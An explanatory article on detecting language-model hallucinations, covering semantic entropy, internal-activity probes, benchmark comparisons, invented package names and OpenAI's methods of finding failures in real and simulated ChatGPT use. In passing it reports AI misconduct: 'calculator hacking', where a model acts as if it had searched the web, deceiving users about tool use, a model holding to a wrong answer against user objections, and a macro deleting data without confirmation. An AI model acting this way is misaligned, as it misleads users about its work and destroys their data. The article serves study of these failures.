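A model that has not learned a fact is likely to give different answers when someone repeats the question, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

The software first gives the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then groups answers with the same meaning. Commonly, two answers go in the same group if a second language model classifies each as following from the other. "She was born in Leeds" and "Her birthplace is Leeds" form one group. "She was born in Yorkshire" follows from both, but neither follows from it, so it goes in a separate group.

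The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, which *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls discrete semantic entropy, p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose that five of ten answers name Leeds, three name York and two name Hull:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

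If all ten answers name Leeds, Leeds has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If they name ten different towns, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms). The detector gives a warning when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

This version needs no probabilities from the developer, so it works on closed models, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. It also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. If the woman was born in Derby, ten answers of "Leeds" still have an entropy of 0.

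Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if a model's preferred answer and 15 further samples were all wrong in the same way. They then tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
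|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition, since errors that never vary have an entropy close to zero. The result is below 0.5 because the model sometimes varies its correct answers. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because those detectors don't compare answers. Repeated errors apparently also look more like correct answers in the model's probabilities and internal activity.

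Tan and colleagues also found that larger Llama and Qwen models made far fewer varying errors than small ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. As models improve, semantic entropy may therefore miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to make a model repeat the same errors more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared answers with and without such reasoning from two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer either way using the same weights. The models answered problems from five benchmarks, eight times per problem. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would match. If three of five wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15", four of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 40%.

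Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. Models also solve more problems when they reason, so the remaining errors could come from unusually misleading problems. But the pattern held in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which the model produced at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning.

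Reasoning also reversed a probability signal in the smaller model, where a high probability for the final answer suggested a correct answer without reasoning but an error with it. A detector tuned in one mode could therefore flag correct answers and miss errors in the other.

Althoubi cites some evidence of the same problem in a commercial model. In work by Ding, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from students' own runs, which did not record the model version. The questions were multiple-choice, and Ding found that some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list.

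### Probes of internal activity

Inside a model, each token corresponds to a long list of numbers at every layer, or stage, of the computation. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists and computes a risk score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The values h₁, h₂ and so on come from the model. Researchers set the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on answers they have labelled true or false, which leaves the model unchanged.

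Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, (h₁, h₂), which average (1, 3) after true answers and (3, 2) after false ones. Subtracting the true average from the false one gives (2, −1), so a simple probe can use the score 2h₁ − h₂. The true average scores −1 and the false average scores 4, so the threshold could be halfway between them, at 1.5. A new answer with the state (2.8, 2.1) scores 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it.

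Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that real probes work in much the same way, although the lists contain about 4,000 numbers. Their probes had an average AUROC of 0.952 across three models and three datasets. The single direction from the average true state to the average false one gave an AUROC of 0.834 by itself, and removing it reduced detection to chance. Answer length alone gave only 0.51–0.61, so the probes were not simply detecting length.

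These probes used pairs of true and false answers that the models had not written. A model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect, since the model assigned them a high enough probability to produce them.

A probe also needs access to the model's internal state, which companies don't provide for closed models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this requirement by running the answer through an open model and probing that model instead. The method can check a closed model's answer, but it gives no evidence about what was in the closed model's training data.

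### Comparing detectors, including stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the confidence that a model states when a user asks for it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared this with 15 other detectors on 17 datasets. The table averages their AUROC results over four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Detector | Question answering | Code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
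| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Similarity between sampled answers | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Probability of judging its own answer "False" | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Probe (a method called SAPLMA) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Stated confidence was one of the weakest signals, with scores between 0.50 and 0.69 across all models and kinds of task. The method in the fifth row also uses the model's judgement of its own answer, but it measures the probability of the word "False" instead of reading a confidence rating. Its better results suggest that the models' probabilities contain information that their stated ratings leave out. The models tested were small, so larger ones may state their confidence more accurately.

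The probe had an advantage because it trained on 60% of each dataset, while the other detectors in the table needed no training. Even so, it did only slightly better than perplexity on code. On tool-calling tasks, it reached 0.86–0.93.

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the tests by Tan and colleagues, where it scored 0.88 on errors that varied. Li and colleagues did not separate varied errors from repeated ones. They also used only five samples per question, and grouping by meaning is harder for programs and summaries than for short answers.

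Small differences in the table may not mean much. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same detector against two sets of labels, one based on word overlap with a reference answer and the other on a language model's judgement. In one case, switching labels changed the detector's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.72.

### Confident errors from familiar patterns

Wang and colleagues studied spurious correlations, one cause of confident errors. These are patterns in the training data that often predict an answer but do not determine it. For example, many people with a surname ending in "-kov" were born in Russia, but the surname does not prove where a particular person was born.

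The researchers created 20,000 imaginary people with six attributes each and trained small models on the biographies of half of them. Each attribute took the value assigned to the person's surname with a set probability, ρ, and a random value otherwise. To test the detectors, the researchers asked the models for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of new people, created by changing a middle name.

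Perplexity, two measures of token uncertainty, an attention-based score and a linear probe all became worse at separating the two groups as ρ increased, and most had failed by ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added the biographies to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Semantic entropy would face the same difficulty. With ρ at 0, a model asked ten times for a new person's birthplace might name ten different cities, which gives an entropy of 2.30 nats. With ρ at 0.9, it might name the surname's usual city nine times and another city once. The entropy would then be only 0.33 nats, close to that of a fact the model has learned.

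The test counts every answer about a new person as a hallucination. But if ρ is 0.9 and a real new person followed the same pattern, a guess based on the surname would be right at least 90% of the time, so high confidence in it would be reasonable. This part of the study therefore mainly shows that detectors can't tell a good guess from a learned fact. The difference still matters because the guess would be wrong for up to one person in ten.

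Training the models to say "I don't know" did not solve the problem. Stronger correlations made them decline fewer questions about unknown people, and they also answered fewer questions correctly about people they knew, almost entirely because they refused more of them. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters, did no better.

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that this is hard to avoid. In their simplified setting, one region of inputs follows a pattern 99% of the time and another is random. They prove that a broad class of learners that generalise well will be highly confident throughout the first region, even about cases they have never seen. Unseen cases would be easy to detect in a learner that only memorised its examples, but such a learner could not generalise. The proof applies to systems much simpler than commercial language models.

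Their tests on real models used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often the names and terms in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When these terms appeared together more often, models including GPT-5 stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently. Detectors also became less accurate on the two open models the researchers tested, and most did little better than chance in the group with the closest associations.

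In one question, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" was about eight times as closely associated with the wrong answer as with the right one. This part of the study shows only a correlation, since questions with close associations may differ from the others in ways that also affect detection.

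The same mechanism could produce confident but false details about private people, such as a home town that merely fits the person's name.

### Detectors on subjects they were not trained on

A probe has a training distribution of its own, and the questions that a user asks may lie outside it. Several studies have trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another:

| Detector | AUROC on the dataset it trained on | AUROC on other datasets |
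|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| ICR Probe | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Individual neurons | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The first three rows come from *TriLens* (2026), which introduced the best of those methods, and the last comes from *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026). The neuron-based classifiers lost the most, but their test was also the hardest. It covered general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and security flaws in code, while the TriLens datasets were more alike.

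Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different "hallucination neurons". Another explanation is that their labels mix different kinds of mistake. Misjudging the tone of a financial sentence, for example, is an error but doesn't involve inventing a fact. The classifiers also used at least 322,000 measurements per answer with only 1,000 questions per subject, which makes it easy to pick up patterns peculiar to one subject.

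How well probes work also seems to depend on the kind of task. *Grounding Probes* trained probes on answers based on supplied documents and tested them on a different collection. The probes scored 0.84–0.94 on question answering but only 0.64–0.70 on summaries, although they had been trained on summaries too.

Some probes transfer much better. In *HACK* (2025), probes lost less than 5% when only the prompt style changed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements beat probes trained on the exam questions used in the test. But transfer can also fail completely. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports scores above 0.95 on familiar data, but a probe trained on an unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other false statements, which means it usually rated a true statement as more likely to be false than a false one.

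A good AUROC on a new subject also doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works. In the two-number example, suppose legal questions add 2 to the first number for every answer, true or false. The average true answer then scores 3 instead of −1, and the average false one scores 8 instead of 4. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is the same, but most true answers now exceed the threshold of 1.5 and trigger a warning. Before using a detector for legal work, people should therefore test it on a sample of legal answers and reset the threshold.

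Detectors without a trained probe can have the same problem. Semantic entropy depends on a second model to group the answers, and that model may have seen no more MoonBit code than the first. If the second model puts equivalent programs into separate groups, the entropy will be high even when all the programs are correct.

### Matching signals to failures

The benchmarks above mostly sort errors by task and not by cause, so the matches in this table are inferences from how each signal works:

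| Failure | Signal to try first | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented details about a person | Repeated answers | Details that the person's name makes likely |
| Invented package or function | Probability of the tokens in its name | Names that the model invents again and again |
| Broken code in a rare language | Model's probability that its own code is wrong | Errors that the model can't recognise in that language |
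| Wrong answer about a long document | Probe trained on answers with their source text | Documents unlike those used to train the probe |
| Outdated fact | None of these is reliable | Most cases |
| Needlessly complex output | None of these is reliable | Most cases |

Combining signals can help when their weaknesses differ. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities from the same samples, so that low confidence can still trigger a warning when all the answers agree. Errors that are both confident and consistent remain difficult to detect, according to the paper.

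A second model may catch some self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore combined a probe of the model that wrote the answer with a probe of another model that read it. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

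None of these signals detects needless complexity, because a bloated program can be correct and a model that routinely writes such code may give every line a high probability. Outdated facts are also hard to detect. A model that learned an old safety limit from many documents can state it with high probability and repeat it every time, and its internal activity may look the same as it does for a fact that is still true. A second model with an equally old training cut-off would probably give the same limit.

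## Detection by outside checks and controlled comparisons

Every test of a model's confidence can miss an outdated safety limit, but anyone who looks up the current rule will find the error. Checks like this compare the answer with something outside the model, so they also work on closed products. They show that an answer is wrong, but not why. To learn whether unfamiliarity caused the error, a user can change one part of the request and see whether the error disappears.

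### Running the code

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, considers invented functions the least harmful kind of hallucination, although they make many developers lose faith in coding models. Running the program produces an error message that the user can paste back into the chat, and coding agents do this on their own. He sees the main danger as code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing, especially since clear names and convincing comments make it look right.

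*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. The macro removed whole rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. Excel showed no error message. The task was ordinary, so the ambiguous request explains the failure better than unfamiliarity with the task does.

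Running a program catches fewer inventions than Willison suggests. Python looks up a function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so an invented function in a rarely used branch, such as the code for a lost connection, can go unnoticed for months. A type checker reads the whole program without running it and can flag that call if it has a description of the library's functions. Neither method detects a wrong result. If a function that counts working days returns 6 for Monday to Friday, only a test with the right answer, 5, will reveal the mistake. The user should supply that answer, because if the model misinterpreted the task, a test it writes may contain the same error.

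### Looking up package names

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) describes a way to find invented packages. A checker lists everything a Python program imports, leaves out what comes with Python, and looks up the rest on PyPI. If PyPI has no package of that name, the checker flags the import and looks for real packages whose names differ by one character.

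This check produces false alarms when done carelessly. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier versions of the paper compared the package names in the answers with lists from 2025. For the November 2026 version, Churilov queried the live registries with two methods on two days and counted a name as absent only if every query failed to find it.

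Churilov also stopped counting correct import statements as inventions when the imported name differs from the package's name. For instance, programmers install PyYAML but write `import yaml`. Together with smaller corrections, these changes lowered every model's invention rate by about a fifth, to between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions.

Churilov asked five models ordinary programming questions, and all five invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript. Dasu and colleagues found the reverse, but they used different models, and their requests already contained a false name.

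If the registry doesn't list a package, the name is almost certainly wrong, unless it belongs to a company's private code. A listed package may still be a case of slopsquatting. Of 2,282 names that the models had invented, 25 appeared on the registries within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had previously used to publish malware, which the registries later removed. Asking the model to check its own suggestion is a weak substitute for a lookup because, as *Names Can Hurt* (2026) warns, the model is prone to the same inventions when it checks.

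### Failures that have no compiler

Willison points out that ordinary prose gets no such automatic check, so readers have to verify the facts themselves. This applies to invented personal details, outdated facts and wrong answers about long documents. Compiling code doesn't reveal needless complexity. Complexity metrics can flag suspicious functions, but someone still has to decide whether the program needs them.

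The safest way to check an answer about a person is to look for a source for each claim separately. In ChatGPT's answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the claims about his home town and three sons would have passed this check, and the claim about a murder conviction would have failed. A claim without a source is unverified but not necessarily false, because many true claims about private people have no source.

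To test for outdated knowledge in one field, such as labour law, a user can write ten questions about events in each of the last 24 months, turn off web search and see when the correct answers stop. That date is an estimate of the model's effective cut-off for the field. The user can then repeat the questions with search on. If the model still gets the recent ones wrong, either the search is not finding the right pages or the model is not using them.

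For long inputs, the operator of a product can log the number of tokens in each request and whether the answer was right. The log should count the tokens that reached the model, since the software may have dropped some of the text. Even then, errors that rise with length may have another cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails at 4% of simple lookups and 24% of comparisons between clauses, however long the input is. If 90% of short requests are lookups, the error rate for short requests is

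0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%

If only 20% of long requests are lookups, the rate for long requests is

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 24% = 20%

Errors in the log would more than triple as inputs get longer, even though length has no effect. The operator should therefore compare short and long inputs within one kind of task.

### Changing one thing at a time

Users of a commercial model can keep the task fixed and change one part of the request, though they can't vary the training data the way researchers did in the wheat-field experiment. They should run each version several times because the output varies by chance.

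| Change | If the error disappears | If the error remains | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a common language in place of a rare one | The model can solve the task itself | The task is too hard or the request unclear | Whether the rare language is unfamiliar or just more difficult |
| Supply the documentation | The model lacked information or could not recall it | The model has trouble applying the information | Whether the training data contained the information |
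| Replace a private name with a famous one | The model can answer such questions about people it knows | Rare names are not the only problem | Whether the model knew anything about the private person |
| Ask about a similar event before the cut-off | The later event was missing from training or had little coverage | The date is probably not the cause | Whether the later question was harder |
| Remove irrelevant text | The extra text caused the error | The fault lies in the task or the remaining text | Whether length, similar passages or dropped text was to blame |

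A third version of the request can settle some of the open questions. For names, the most useful third version is one about an invented person of the same nationality. If the model writes an equally detailed biography of the invented person, its answer about the private person probably isn't based on real information either.

For long inputs, Liu recommends testing a version of the input in which neutral text of the same length replaces the irrelevant text. If this restores the right answer, similar or contradictory passages caused the error, not length. Liu's models were right only 25–52% of the time on short inputs that contained at least one contradiction, though they were otherwise almost always right on short inputs.

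Users can also ask the model to quote the passage it needs, which shows whether the text reached it. In an example from Du and colleagues, a problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question asking for x3. The model correctly repeated all three equations but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2, an error that dropped text can't explain.

Du and colleagues based a remedy on this. They put the model's quotation and the question into a new, short prompt, which improved GPT-4o's results on the RULER benchmark by up to 4%.

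### A constructed coding case

This case is constructed, and all its numbers are invented. A developer wants a chat model to write programs with version 3 of a small open-source library for invoices. Version 3 came out after the model's knowledge cut-off and renamed many functions. The developer prepares 20 short tasks with tests, turns off web search and asks for one program per task under each of six conditions:

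| Condition | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Version 3, no documentation | 4 |
| A widely used library instead | 18 |
| Version 2, from before the cut-off | 12 |
| Version 3 with its full documentation (40,000 tokens) | 13 |
| Version 3 with equally long documentation of an unrelated library | 4 |
| Version 3 with only the relevant pages (2,000 tokens) | 17 |

The model passes 18 tasks with the widely used library, so it can do most of them. Version 2 of the small library does the same job as version 3 under the old names, so the drop from 12 passes to 4 points to the release date as the cause. The gap between 18 and 12 is harder to interpret, because the small library could be rare in the training data or awkward to use.

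The full documentation raises the score from 4 to 13 on the same tasks and version. Equally long documentation of another library doesn't help, so the improvement must come from the content. Ten tasks go from fail to pass and one goes from pass to fail. If the documentation made no difference, each of those 11 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

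Supplying only the relevant pages raises the score again, to 17. Five tasks improve and one gets worse, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the developer would need more tasks to conclude that the irrelevant pages had caused errors.

Two of the three remaining failures also occur with the widely used library, so those tasks are probably too hard for the model. The third program runs without an error, and only the test reveals that it rounds the tax wrongly. It does so because version 3 changed a default setting that the documentation doesn't mention.

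Giving the model the relevant documentation pages fixed 13 of the original 16 failures, so missing knowledge of version 3 was probably the main cause. Given version 3's release date, the training data very likely lacked this knowledge. With an older library, the same improvement would be weaker evidence of missing knowledge, because the documentation might only have helped the model recall something it had learned poorly.

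### What users' replies reveal

A developer can run comparisons like these only on errors that someone has found. To look for unknown ones, OpenAI examines how people respond to ChatGPT. Sheahan explains that reasoning models read past conversations from users who allow this, and pick out those in which the user's mood worsened. Without needing a list of faults to look for, the models then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and group similar faults together.

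In one conversation, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and described a different earthquake, and it kept to its answer even though the user objected several times.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. But most violations may still occur elsewhere. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, which is an invented figure, those conversations contain only

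(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 18%

of all conversations with violations. The method would miss the other 82%, including every case in which a satisfied user believes a false answer.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how common such cases are. They had language models label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models labeled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these failures and gave some sign in 12%, while the remaining 9% were mixed. When newer models such as GPT-5.4 answered 2,000 of the requests, the failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, but most failures were still invisible.

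The 79% probably overstates how much users overlook. In most of these conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The most common type of invisible failure was an abrupt end to the conversation, but people also leave abruptly when they have what they need.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which fits Willison's point that running code exposes errors. Visibility also varied with users' skill in *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), in which a model rated how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 27,000 conversations. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled. A company that relies on users' reactions will therefore learn most about the problems of programmers and skilled users.

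Checking a random sample of answers against outside sources avoids this bias. If reviewers find no errors in 300 answers, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, as long as they would have recognised an error.

### Simulating a release

OpenAI has also tried to find failures before a model is released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the misbehaviour rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

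The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A standard OpenAI test, made up of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, was right for seven of the 13.

For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts of the rates themselves were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software environment. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining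 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The simulation can find errors that no user notices because it doesn't depend on complaints, but only if the grader detects them. A grader with an old knowledge cut-off may accept an outdated safety limit. The 20 categories covered disallowed content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools, so OpenAI would need new categories to count wrong birthdays or overly complex programs. The researchers also had to exclude conversations with file attachments, which probably removed many of the longest inputs.

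Rare failures are also easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Outsiders can run a rougher version with WildChat. Across three GPT-5 models, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### When the users change

A model can also become less reliable because different people start to use it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested this with a framework called LENS. They used WildChat to build 192 settings in which the training prompts and the test prompts came from different periods, groups of users or places. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models.

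GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test, and judged which were better. As in the wheat-field experiment, only one factor varied, which here was the training.

| What differed | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
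| Place | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

Most of the other comparisons were ties. Higher similarity scores mean more similar prompts, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. Seegmiller and Preum report a 73% average loss, which is the share of comparisons the models lost, not a drop in accuracy. The models could lose that many comparisons even if their answers were only slightly worse.

The measured shift in prompts doesn't explain the losses. Prompts differed less between user groups than between time periods, but the models lost about twice as often in the user-group tests. One reason may be that the oracle in the time-period tests also trained on the earlier months, so it and the model it was compared with had similar training data.

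Repeated prompts may be another reason for the oracle's advantage. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent variations of the same template. They kept exact copies of test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but near-copies may have remained. If so, the oracle's advantage would come from familiarity with particular templates and would be weak evidence of how well a model copes with new users in general.

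LENS can't detect errors that both models make. If two answers contain the same outdated fact, GPT-4o may still choose one or declare a tie, and the error does not affect the result.
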